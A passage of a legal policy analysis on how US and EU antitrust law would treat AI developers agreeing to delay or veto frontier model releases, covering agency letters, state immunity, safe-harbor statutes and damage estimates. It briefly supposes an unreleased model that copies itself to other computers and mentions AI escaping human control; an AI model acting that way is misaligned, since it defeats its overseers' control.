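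The agencies moved much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. By early April the Division had cleared a plan by McKesson, Cardinal Health and other medical distributors to work with the government on getting protective equipment to hospitals. In July it cleared Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other drug companies to exchange information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The companies wanted to prepare production before anyone knew which treatments would work, and they promised not to exchange prices.

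AI developers could cite these letters to show that the agencies can answer quickly in an emergency. The letters offer less support for withholding a model, because the distributors and drug companies were trying to produce and deliver more. A May 2020 letter to American pork producers comes a little closer. Outbreaks had closed packing plants, and the producers wanted to share information about killing and disposing of pigs they could not sell. But the closures had already kept those pigs off the market, whereas AI developers would be choosing to keep a finished model off it.

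The FTC gives advisory opinions under similar rules. The commissioners answer novel or important questions themselves and leave the rest to staff, whose advice does not bind the commissioners. They can withdraw an opinion. If they do, they will not proceed against a company for what it did in good faith before the withdrawal, provided it disclosed all the facts and stops promptly. The FTC normally refuses to give an opinion that would require an extensive investigation, and it could well refuse on that ground if developers with 85% of the market asked about a plan to vote on one another's releases.

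The European Commission offers informal guidance letters on new or unresolved questions. In July 2025 it issued two, one to port companies that wanted to buy electric equipment together and one to car makers that wanted to negotiate patent licenses as a group. Companies that follow such a letter in good faith can expect the Commission not to fine them, but national authorities and courts may disagree with the letter.

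None of these letters binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. If either sues, the developers could show the judge the letter. Mondaq notes that agency guidance can be persuasive in private and state cases, but the judge is free to reject it. A developer might still want a letter because it makes a federal case unlikely and commits the developers to a precise description of what they will and will not do. However, it also gives a plaintiff that description, which is a serious drawback if the judge views the agreement less favorably than the Division did.

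### Threat data and release dates

The Justice Department and the FTC can also publish general advice. They did so in April 2014 because companies had told the government that fear of antitrust suits kept them from warning one another about cyberattacks. To reassure them, the agencies relied on a letter from 2000 in which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had cleared an exchange of security information among electricity companies.

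Their reasoning depended on the kind of information involved. A threat signature, for example, is a pattern in computer code or network traffic that identifies a known attack. A bank that receives one from a competitor can block the attack, but it learns nothing about what the competitor charges or plans to sell. The companies also have little reason to share signatures except to protect themselves.

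The same reasoning applies to many warnings between AI developers. OpenAI could send Google a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, or the account details of a criminal group that has been using chatbots to write malware. But the reasoning does not extend to release dates, because if Google learns that OpenAI will hold its next model until March, Google can take until March to finish its own without fear of losing customers. In 2014 the agencies did not suggest that competitors could share such plans.

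A report that an unreleased model has learned to copy itself to other computers contains both a safety warning and commercially sensitive information. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by sending such reports to an outside body, which would remove the model's name, its test scores and anything about its launch before passing on the warning. The warning would be less useful without the scores, which may help other engineers judge how close their own models are to the same behavior.

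The agencies could confirm in an updated statement that such reports are acceptable, but they cannot create an exemption that way. In January 2025 the FTC issued a policy statement on workers who organize for better pay. As Mondaq explains, the FTC could interpret the exemption Congress had already given to labor, but could not create a new one. Congress has given no comparable exemption to AI developers who delay their models.

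### Whether anyone has asked

Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered AI companies a meeting in September 2026, though none had asked for one. Koenig reported that the companies that approached regulators by early October wanted a broad exemption. No agency letter can grant such an exemption.

As of early December, no AI developer appears to have received a business review letter, and the Justice Department had apparently not published the update Woodward was considering to the 2014 statement. A request could be pending, since the Division normally publishes requests only when it answers them. The Department set up a task force on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The founding memorandum, dated October 13, directs the task force to coordinate investigations and develop guidance on prosecutions and compliance, among other duties. The duties listed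 in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* do not include advising on safety agreements between competitors.

The developers' reluctance to request letters is understandable. Felstead considers a business review more onerous than general guidelines and suggests that the Department invite laboratories to apply. Several of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommended letters, though one asked for "prompt (!)" replies and another doubted that the present agencies would handle them well. A developer would probably get a useful answer about threat reports, but if it asked about a joint delay, it might get a written warning that its customers could quote in court.

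### When a state takes responsibility

A state government can give developers immunity from federal antitrust suits, including private ones, which no federal agency can do. The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). California required raisin growers to deliver at least 70% of their crop to pools run by a committee, which kept much of it off the market to support the price. This would plainly have been illegal if the growers had arranged it among themselves. The Supreme Court allowed it because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state acting as a government. The Court added that a state cannot protect private companies simply by authorizing them to violate the Act.

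The Court turned that qualification into a test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). A restraint is immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed it as policy and actively supervises it. The case concerned a California law that required wine merchants to charge resale prices set by producers. The law met the first condition but failed the second, because no official set the prices or reviewed whether they were reasonable. The Court therefore denied immunity and treated the arrangement as private price fixing.

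Giving the private group an official title does not remove the need for supervision. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practicing dentists, elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The Court listed what supervision requires at a minimum:

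- The supervisor reviews the substance of a decision as well as the procedure.
- The supervisor has the power to veto or change it.
- The supervisor actually uses these powers, since the mere possibility of review is not enough.
- The supervisor is not an active participant in the market.

If a state passed a law allowing the four developers in the hypothetical scheme to vote on one another's models, an official would have to examine the test results behind every blocked release and be able to overturn the vote. The review would also have to finish within days, because a longer one could use up the model's lead. Few state agencies employ people who can tell whether a hacking test was sound, and an official who always accepted the developers' opinion would not be supervising them.

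Replacing the developers with independent experts would greatly reduce the need for supervision only if the experts were state officials with no stake in the market. A private organization of experts would still have to meet both *Midcal* conditions, however independent it was.

State protection also has geographical limits. California can shield conduct from the Sherman Act, but not from Texas's antitrust statute or the EU's Article 101. Since developers usually release a model nationwide, other states might challenge California's power to decide what their residents can buy.

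### California's laws on verification and audits

California's governor signed two AI bills relevant to this question in September 2026. SB 813 covers independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 covers state enrollment of AI auditors. Both concern outsiders who check a developer's work, rather than agreements between rival developers on whether one of them may sell a model.

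Such laws can make a safety standard more credible without making a veto immune from antitrust law. Approving verifiers does not by itself establish a state policy of replacing competition among developers. To meet the first *Midcal* condition, the legislature would have to authorize joint limits on release or pass a law that foreseeably leads to them. To meet the second, a state official would have to review individual refusals. Checking an auditor's qualifications once and keeping its name on a register would fall well short, because the official would never examine a decision about a model.

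If the four developers promised one another to release only verified models, that promise would be their own agreement, even if the state had approved the verifier.

Other states have passed frontier AI laws. According to Tam, in *United States*, developers in California must make their safety frameworks public and report serious incidents, a New York law called the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. The reporting and audit duties do not give rivals power over a release or permit developers to coordinate one.

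### A legal duty not to release

Developers have the strongest protection when a law forbids the release and leaves them nothing to agree on. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), California landlords argued that Berkeley's rent control amounted to price fixing because it made all of them keep their rents down. The Supreme Court found no agreement. The city alone had imposed the limits, and landlords who obeyed were not conspiring with it or with one another. A law that prohibited the release of any model above a published cyber threshold would work the same way. Even if every developer held back its model on the same day and customers lost as much as they would under a private pact, customers could not sue the developers under Section 1 for obeying the law.

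The government has to make the decision itself. The wine merchants in *Midcal* were obeying a law, but it enforced prices that private companies had chosen. A statute that banned any release to which two rivals objected would have the same defect, because it would enforce the rivals' choice. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke* (1997) that Article 101 does not apply when legislation leaves companies no room to compete, but can apply if they still have some freedom and use it to restrict competition further.

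Amodei has moved toward a legislative solution in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines federal legislation with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. If four developers promised one another the same 60-day wait without a statute, they would have a withholding agreement.

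Tam counts several bipartisan proposals for evaluations before release and for powers to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress had enacted none of them by late November. Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It needs no legal protection for that delay if it made the decision alone.

Even a statutory ban would protect developers only for the delay it required. If the law required a 60-day wait and the four developers agreed to wait 120 days, they would have to defend the second 60 days as their own agreement.

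## Statutory safe harbors as models for an AI safety consortium

Congress can let a private group of AI developers decide whether to delay a model's release and give the group's members a safe harbor from antitrust law. The safe harbor may remove liability altogether or only reduce the damages. Congress has passed several for industries that wanted to cooperate on research, security or the content of television programs, but most of them don't cover agreements to keep a product off the market.

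### Joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) began as a 1984 law on joint research. According to Felstead, its supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standard-setting bodies in 2004. Its definition of a joint venture covers experiments, tests of models and prototypes, and exchanges of research data.

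Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason, even in a suit under a similar state law and whether or not its members notify the government. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, interest and legal costs instead of treble damages. The agencies publish the members' names and the venture's purpose, but they do not approve the venture and can still sue. Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason provision protects people "making or performing a contract", so informal help between two companies' researchers may fall outside it.

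The four developers in the hypothetical scheme could use the NCRPA for their joint cyber evaluation, but not for the veto. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides its products, with narrow exceptions. It also excludes most limits on a member's other research, so it would not cover a joint pause in training either. Exclusion does not automatically make an agreement illegal, but it leaves the agreement subject to ordinary antitrust law, including the per se rule. Holland & Knight therefore describe the existing safe harbors as only partial protection for agreements to slow AI development.

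The 2004 extension protects an organization that writes voluntary standards through an open and balanced procedure, with due process, an appeal and a search for consensus. It covers drafting and interpreting standards and certifying products against them. If the law had existed in the 1970s, the mechanical engineers' society could have filed a notice and limited what it owed Hydrolevel to the company's actual loss. But companies that take part for commercial reasons remain liable for treble damages, so the law would not have helped the steel makers that packed the meeting on plastic conduit. A body run by four developers alone would probably fail the balance requirement. The law would not protect even a balanced body that enforced a ban on release, because it covers only work on voluntary standards.

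### Cyber threats and television violence

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes antitrust liability altogether for the conduct it covers. Companies may exchange cyber threat indicators, such as the signature of an attack, and help one another prevent or investigate attacks. They do not need to notify an antitrust agency. The exemption does not cover boycotts or exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", which clearly includes a model's release date.

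The Act may no longer be in force. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress then extended it for short periods, through September 30, 2026. A draft AI bill would have renewed it through fiscal 2035, but ArcaMax, a news site, reported in June 2026 that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal. Unless Congress has extended the Act again, it protects developers only for what they shared while it was in force.

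Congress gave broadcasters a shorter and narrower exemption. The industry had abandoned its code of conduct in the early 1980s after the Justice Department challenged the code's limits on advertising. Broadcasters later said that antitrust law kept them from discussing violent programs together. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 let them develop and publish voluntary guidelines on violence for three years, beginning that December. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards in December 1992, and the exemption expired on schedule a year later.

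The television Act did not protect any discussion or agreement that resulted in a boycott. The networks could agree on standards for responsible broadcasting, but they could not safely agree to refuse a producer's programs. A similar law could let AI developers set a common threshold for a model's hacking ability, but they would lose its protection if they then jointly refused to host a model that exceeded the threshold.

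### Agreements that the government starts

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering a release veto. Under section 708, the President or an agency acting for him can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may directly threaten the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. Government officials run the meetings, keep a full transcript and let the antitrust agencies attend. Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find, after consulting the FTC, that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.

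A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. The company must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, and it loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Section 708 itself has no expiry date, unlike most of the Act's other main powers, which Congress must renew periodically.

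In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to set up an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies for the pandemic. The companies cooperated to increase the supply of masks and drugs for hospitals or direct it where it was most needed. The text of section 708 does not limit it to increasing supply, so an administration could argue that it also covers an agreement to hold back a model with exceptional hacking skills, because doing so protects power grids and hospitals. No court has ruled on such a use.

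Under this procedure, the developers' voting rule would probably fail the Attorney General's test, because an independent panel would do less harm to competition. The procedure is also slow. The pandemic agreement took effect about five months after the President declared a national emergency, so an agreement on AI would have to be in place before a dangerous model appeared.

| Statute | Conduct it covers | Type of protection | Conditions and supervision | When it ends | Would it cover a release veto? |
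|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA, joint ventures | Joint research, testing and production | Rule of reason, and actual damages after notice | Notice to both agencies, which do not approve the venture | No end date | No, because it excludes limits on members' products |
| NCRPA, standards bodies | Writing, interpreting and applying voluntary standards | The same, but for the organization only | Open, balanced procedure with an appeal; notice for reduced damages | No end date | No |
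| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exchanging threat information and help against attacks | Exemption | Cybersecurity purpose; no antitrust supervisor | September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended it again | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Agreements that the government initiates for national defense | Defense against federal and state antitrust cases | Government certification and an Attorney General's finding; transcripts | Each agreement after five years, unless renewed | Possibly, if the government starts and approves it |
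| Television Program Improvement Act | Joint guidelines on television violence | Exemption | No boycott; no supervisor | Ended in December 1993 | No |

### Proposals for research and testing

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposes a 25% market-share limit for research collaborations, higher than its general limit of 20%. Its reason is that competitors often benefit from one company's discoveries, so each company invests less in research than would be best for society. ICLE would also let a collaboration keep its protection for two years after its members' share grew past the limit, so that the collaboration would not lose protection by succeeding. ICLE took both the 25% limit and the grace period from the EU's rules on research agreements.

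The leading developers' combined market share is far above either limit, so they would benefit more from ICLE's proposal for sharing technical threat information. It would apply to companies of any market share, as long as they excluded current information about prices and output. Customers could still sue, since the proposal is for agency guidelines rather than a statute.

*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) also favors generous treatment of joint AI research and safety testing. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, thinks legal uncertainty leads companies to abandon useful projects that would have mostly benefited others. Although he worries mainly about excessive enforcement, his safe harbors would exclude "naked agreements" on output, and so would not protect a bare promise to withhold models.

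Felstead proposes amending the NCRPA to cover some limits on output. Under the amendment, developers could agree to a pause if they showed that it reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and if the process was transparent, limited in time and open to review. The per se rule would not apply to a qualifying pause, and notifying the agencies would limit the damages.

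The amendment might still not protect the pause itself. The NCRPA requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and the engineers lost in 1978 because of the same limit. The developers could present their evidence about cyberattacks at trial, but a judge might find it irrelevant to competition. To solve that problem, Congress would have to state that preventing the specified harm counts as a justification, or exempt the pause outright.

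### A bill that exempts joint delays

Felstead's other main suggestion is an exemption for safety information, modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity Act. Developers already have a use for such an exemption. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other developers.

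In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would have exempted exchanges of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models from antitrust law. Felstead thought the bill had considerable merit. A later version, which Representative Bob Latta offered in the House as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also covered exchanges of information meant to coordinate a delay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also exempt the agreement to delay itself.

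Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced this bill on July 23, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics's record, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The record lists nine co-sponsors from both parties for the House version, introduced the same day. News reports have described the bill mainly as an information-sharing measure. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, for example, calls it a narrow carveout for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

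The sponsors have encouraged that description. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, begins with foreign companies that copy American models by sending them huge numbers of prompts. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The summary mentions "coordinated action" only in passing, as something that requires advance notice to the Justice Department.

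The bill would let two or more companies agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered security risk. Covered risks include offensive cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of these harms. A joint slowdown of the kind that Amodei proposed in September could therefore qualify.

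The companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction before they began, but they would not need an answer. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if they failed to prove this, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall. For example, withholding a model capable of hacking might increase those risks if the people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks could not use it. Harm to customers would not be enough to stop an agreement that met the bill's other terms.

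This bill would give the four developers a much better defense than they have now, though not a complete one. A customer could still sue and ask for their emails. A member that had voted against a rival's model partly to protect its own sales would probably lose the exemption. The notice must also describe a "specific" risk and the scope of the restriction, so one notice about a permanent voting scheme may not cover every model that the scheme later blocks.

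The bill is weakest on penalties. Schiff's office says boycotts would stay illegal, but the clause that excludes them applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for delays has no such clause, and it is not limited to delays of the members' own models. Developers that cut off a competitor's cloud capacity could therefore argue that they were limiting the "use" of dangerous AI. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly and might reject this argument, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

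The Senate bill's information exemption also has fewer exclusions than the 2015 cybersecurity Act. It still excludes price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but not exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Developers would still need a security purpose for anything they exchanged, and would have to keep it from employees who might use it for something else. Those requirements are harder to enforce than a plain ban on sharing launch plans.

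The bill's progress is unclear. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier that year. Asianet Newsable cited a Bloomberg source as saying that the Banks–Schiff bill had been added to the defense bill. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill's final text in early December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. One of its House sponsors, George Whitesides, co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety.

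### What a statute for a veto would need

The July bill protects a delay but does not specify who should decide on one. A statute that let developers set up a system for blocking a competitor's releases would need tighter rules.

Almost any frontier model has some potential to help with a cyber weapon, so an exemption based on a broad list of risks would give developers little guidance and customers little protection. A statute could instead exempt an agreement to block or delay a model only if the model exceeds a published threshold in a test that a government laboratory has repeated. An agreement to delay all next-generation models regardless of their test results would then get no exemption.

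An independent panel should decide whether to block or delay a release, with competitors giving evidence but not voting, as under the 1986 law on hospital peer review. A federal official should be able to overturn the panel's decision within days.

The exemption should cover only the consortium members' own models and expressly exclude any agreement to withhold cloud capacity, chips or distribution from another company. A developer could then escape the veto more easily by refusing to join or by resigning. Congress could address this by letting a public authority ask a judge to stop any developer's dangerous release, but it should not let the members punish the developer themselves.

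Each block should have an expiry date, and the statute itself should also expire after a few years. Three years was enough for the television networks to write their guidelines, but AI developers would probably need to show results sooner, because a threshold written for today's models may be useless in a year.

The panel should give the Justice Department and the FTC its test results, its reasons and any messages from competitors about the release. The July bill would keep the companies' notices secret and let the government use them only to seek an injunction. Some secrecy is necessary, because a notice may describe how to carry out an attack. But the public could safely know which companies had agreed to a delay and when it would end. Without that information, a customer might never learn of an agreement they could challenge.

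To protect a consortium from state claims, Congress would have to mention state antitrust law expressly, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that federal antitrust law does not displace state laws that let more types of customers sue. Congress did this in the NCRPA and the Defense Production Act. The July bill borrows the 2015 cybersecurity Act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws consistent with the federal ones. Writing the definition out in full would be safer than relying on an Act that may have expired.

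Congress would also have to choose between an exemption and a limit on damages. An exemption would leave a wrongly blocked developer with no antitrust remedy. Congress might do better to rule out damages when the panel followed the statute but let the developer ask a judge for an injunction. The developer could then get its model released quickly, and the panel's members would not risk paying for an honest mistake.

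### Whether an exemption would outlast its purpose

Antitrust exemptions often survive for decades. In 1945 Congress exempted much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where the states regulated it. Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurers only in 2021, and other insurers still have it. In 2007 a commission that Congress created to review the antitrust laws recommended that new exemptions come with an expiry date, but the July bill does not include one.

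If an antitrust exemption has an expiry date, the companies that benefit must persuade Congress that they still need it. Otherwise, opponents must find the votes to repeal it while those companies lobby to keep it. The television exemption ended because Congress did not extend it in time.

The cybersecurity Act's expiry date, however, left companies without protection for several weeks in 2025, and a later dispute over a federal agency delayed its renewal, although few people objected to sharing attack signatures. In a statute on AI, Congress could make the exemption for warnings about attacks permanent, since it does customers little harm, and let the exemption for agreements to delay a release expire unless Congress renewed it.

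An expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was worried that short-term politics would also shape the exemption. The history of the Law Reform Institute's draft gives some support to that concern, because in little more than a year it grew from a proposal to let developers warn one another into a bill that would let them agree on delays. According to Schiff's office, the bill's supporters include Google, the advocacy group Encode AI, and a network of health organizations that share information about attacks. Google would be among the first to benefit, while the other two support the bill for different reasons.

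Some lawmakers fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. How much it would do so depends on what it permits. An exemption for sharing threat information would help a small developer if it could join on equal terms, and it may need the help more than OpenAI does because it has fewer lawyers and security staff. An exemption for agreements to delay releases is more dangerous to small developers, because the leading companies could pause together while keeping their existing customers, and could write a test that a newcomer would struggle to pass. The ban on penalties and the independent panel would remove much of that danger, but the leading companies would still have a financial motive to agree to a slowdown.

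Some members of Congress would rather have the government decide whether a model can be released. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework in October that would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. She has not yet introduced it as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Developers would have no say over one another's models and would not need an antitrust exemption to comply. But a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new agency. A start-up could find the charter requirement a greater obstacle than a delay agreed by its competitors.

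### Effect in Europe

A US exemption would not bind the European Commission. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 1988, at an earlier stage of the litigation that led to its 1993 ruling on parallel conduct. Some of the American wood pulp producers in the case belonged to an export association that a 1918 US law exempted from American antitrust rules, and they argued that the EU should not punish what their own country allowed. The Court answered that the US law permitted export cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have obeyed both legal systems.

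AI developers relying on the July bill would be in the same position. Congress would have allowed but not required them to delay a model. If they withheld it from European customers as well, the Commission could apply Article 101 to the agreement. They could release it in Europe and delay it only in the United States, but criminals anywhere could then use it against American hospitals. A delay meant to prevent attacks has to cover both markets, so the developers would still need to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3) or persuade the EU to pass its own law.

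## Four designs compared, with the financial exposure of each

The four developers in the hypothetical scheme could keep their cyber test and threshold and change only what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. In the original design, releasing such a model requires the consent of three of the four members, and a member that releases without it loses its threat reports and cloud capacity. The members could instead promise to obey an independent panel, have the panel publish its finding but let each developer decide alone, or ask a public authority to enforce the threshold by law.

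| Design | Likely US classification | Likely EU classification | Feature that does most legal damage | What safety loses without that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by rivals | Output restriction, probably illegal per se; the penalties may add a group boycott | Restriction by object, with little prospect of exemption | Competitors' discretion over a finished model | Rivals' engineers cannot stop a danger that the written threshold missed |
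| Independent panel with power to bind | Withholding agreement, with a serious risk of per se condemnation | Probably a restriction by object; an exemption is possible but hard to prove | The promise to obey | No developer can count on the others to hold back |
| Independent panel that only publishes its finding | Voluntary standard, judged under the rule of reason and probably lawful | Probably outside Article 101(1) if the procedure is open and transparent | Findings that reveal a competitor's unreleased model and launch date | Defenders get less warning |
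| Threshold enforced by a public authority | No agreement, so obeying it does not violate Section 1 | Article 101 does not apply where the law leaves no choice | Anything the developers still decide together, such as a longer wait | Developers cannot act together before officials do |

Replacing the rivals' vote with a panel reduces safety the least. The rivals' engineers can still give the panel evidence. The rivals lose the power to stop a model that passes the written test but worries people who have worked on similar ones, though the panel could handle most such cases by ordering another test. The developers have little reason to keep the vote, since a plaintiff could use it as good evidence of a commercial motive.

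Dropping the promise to obey the panel sacrifices much more, since each developer holds back partly because it expects its rivals to do the same. The subscribers suing Anthropic and its competitors object that the companies' plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware. A panel that only publishes its findings avoids that objection, but the developers wanted collective restraint.

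The panel's published warning could still be used against a developer that ignored it. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could show the warning to a jury in a negligence suit. Each developer could also admit outside evaluators, which is the first step in Dario Amodei's proposal. Holland & Knight report that he compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, and point out that a company can admit them without coordinating with competitors. If the evaluators published what they saw, the developers would know whether their competitors were taking warnings seriously, without having promised each other anything.

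The panel could avoid revealing launch dates by publishing only when a model comes out, but hospitals and software makers would lose weeks they could have used to repair their systems.

### What subscribers could claim

Suppose the four developers together have ten million US subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and the scheme delays better models by six months. The subscribers pay $1.2 billion in that time. If the delay makes the service worth 5% less to them, they lose $60 million, or $6 each. A court would treble this to $180 million and add the plaintiffs' legal fees. The inputs are all assumptions, and the damages change in proportion to each.

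| Loss of value | Length of delay | Damages | After trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One month | $10 million | $30 million |
| 1% | Six months | $12 million | $36 million |
| 5% | Six months | $60 million | $180 million |
| 20% | Six months | $240 million | $720 million |

Developers would owe the same amount whether rivals or an independent panel ordered the delay, because subscribers go without the better model either way. A fair procedure may improve the developers' chances of winning, but it does not reduce what they owe if they lose. An expiry date does reduce that amount, as the first row of the table shows. The NCRPA's limit on damages would not apply, because that Act does not cover a promise to withhold a product.

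Business customers could claim far more than individual subscribers. If they spent $20 billion on the four developers' models over the same six months and also lost 5% of the value, their damages would be $1 billion, or $3 billion after trebling. Customers that bought through another company's cloud service might have to sue under state law, because federal damages generally go only to direct purchasers.

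The blocked developer might sue too. If the delay cost it $300 million in profit, it could claim $900 million, five times the subscribers' award. Its rivals would answer that it had signed the agreement. In 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court let a franchisee sue its franchisor over restrictions in a franchise the franchisee had sought, as the Court recalled in a footnote to *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981). A small developer that had to accept the scheme's terms could rely on that decision, but a founder that helped write them would have a weaker claim.

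### One developer may owe the whole award

Antitrust defendants are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of them. Under federal antitrust law, a defendant that pays more than its share has no right to recover the excess from the others. This right, called contribution, is available in most accident cases.

In *Texas Industries*, the Court unanimously refused to give an antitrust defendant a right to contribution, which would have made its alleged co-conspirators share the damages. A construction company had sued one maker of ready-mix concrete near New Orleans, alleging that it had fixed prices with other firms, and the concrete maker tried to bring in three competitors to share any damages. The Court found that Congress had created treble damages to punish and deter violations, and had shown no interest in "softening the blow on joint wrongdoers".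 It left any change to Congress. Opponents of contribution had argued that companies would hesitate more to join a conspiracy if each might have to pay all the damages.

A developer with 5% of the subscribers in the example would owe its own customers $9 million after trebling, but a court could order it to pay the full $180 million. The blocked developer would also be liable to subscribers for the delay of its own model because it agreed to the scheme, and it could not make the rivals that voted for the delay pay a share.

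This rule pressures each defendant to settle early. Courts generally subtract earlier settlements from the trebled total. If three developers settled for $10 million each, the fourth would face $150 million at trial instead of an equal share of $45 million. Defendants can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to divide a judgment. Such agreements are common once a lawsuit has begun, but if the developers signed one when they founded the scheme, a plaintiff would argue that they expected to lose.

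An evaluator or panel that joined the agreement could also be liable for the full damages. A nonprofit with a budget of $20 million could not pay $180 million, so it would need insurance or a promise from the developers to cover its losses. It would be safer as an adviser that published test results and took no part in any agreement to withhold models.

### Why the loss would be hard to prove

Plaintiffs would have to put a value on a model that nobody released, and they could infer little from subscription prices. ChatGPT's standard plan stayed at $20 a month for years while its models improved greatly. Plaintiffs could argue that competition had given subscribers more for the same money until the agreement stopped this. The developers could reply that a new model has no measurable price if customers pay nothing extra for it. An economist could survey subscribers about what they would pay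 for a better model, or compare the four developers' products with those of a company outside the scheme. But the outsider might have improved faster for other reasons, such as a new data center.

The economist would also have to separate the agreed delay from the time each developer would have spent on testing without the agreement. If developers would have spent two of the six months testing anyway, the damages in the main example would fall from $60 million to $40 million. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a class of more than two million cable subscribers because their damages estimate did not isolate the harm covered by the one theory the trial judge had accepted.

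A subscriber who writes software every day may lose a lot from a delay, while one who asks for recipes may lose nothing. The developers would use such differences to argue against a class action. But if the plaintiffs proved that the agreement had hurt them, a court would accept a reasonable estimate of their losses, because the violation would have made an exact figure impossible.

Arbitration clauses, which SpaceXAI has tried to use against its subscribers, could matter more than any of this evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a company can enforce a clause requiring individual arbitration even if an antitrust claim would cost more to prove than the customer could win. Few subscribers would pay an economist to help prove a claim worth $18. But lawyers can file thousands of individual claims at once, and the company's share of the filing fees may then exceed the damages.

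### Fines in the EU

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2002) allows the European Commission to fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, or up to $4 billion for a developer with $40 billion in turnover. National authorities can impose similarly large fines, because a 2019 EU directive requires every member state to set its maximum at 10% or more, in the chapter *Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments*.

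To set a fine, the European Commission starts with a percentage of the company's yearly sales of the affected product, usually 15% to 20% for a cartel, and multiplies it by the length of the infringement in years. It then adds a one-time charge of 15% to 25% of a year's sales to deter even short cartels, according to its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2011).

Suppose $8 billion of the developer's turnover comes from selling the affected models in Europe, and the Commission uses 16% for both parts of the fine. A six-month scheme would lead to a fine of $1.92 billion, made up of $640 million for the duration and a one-time charge of $1.28 billion. A three-year scheme would bring the total to $5.12 billion, which the limit would reduce to $4 billion. The Commission would probably count the whole time the agreement was in force, even if the panel had blocked only one model for 30 days.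 An expiry date on each block therefore reduces the fine much less than it reduces the American damages.

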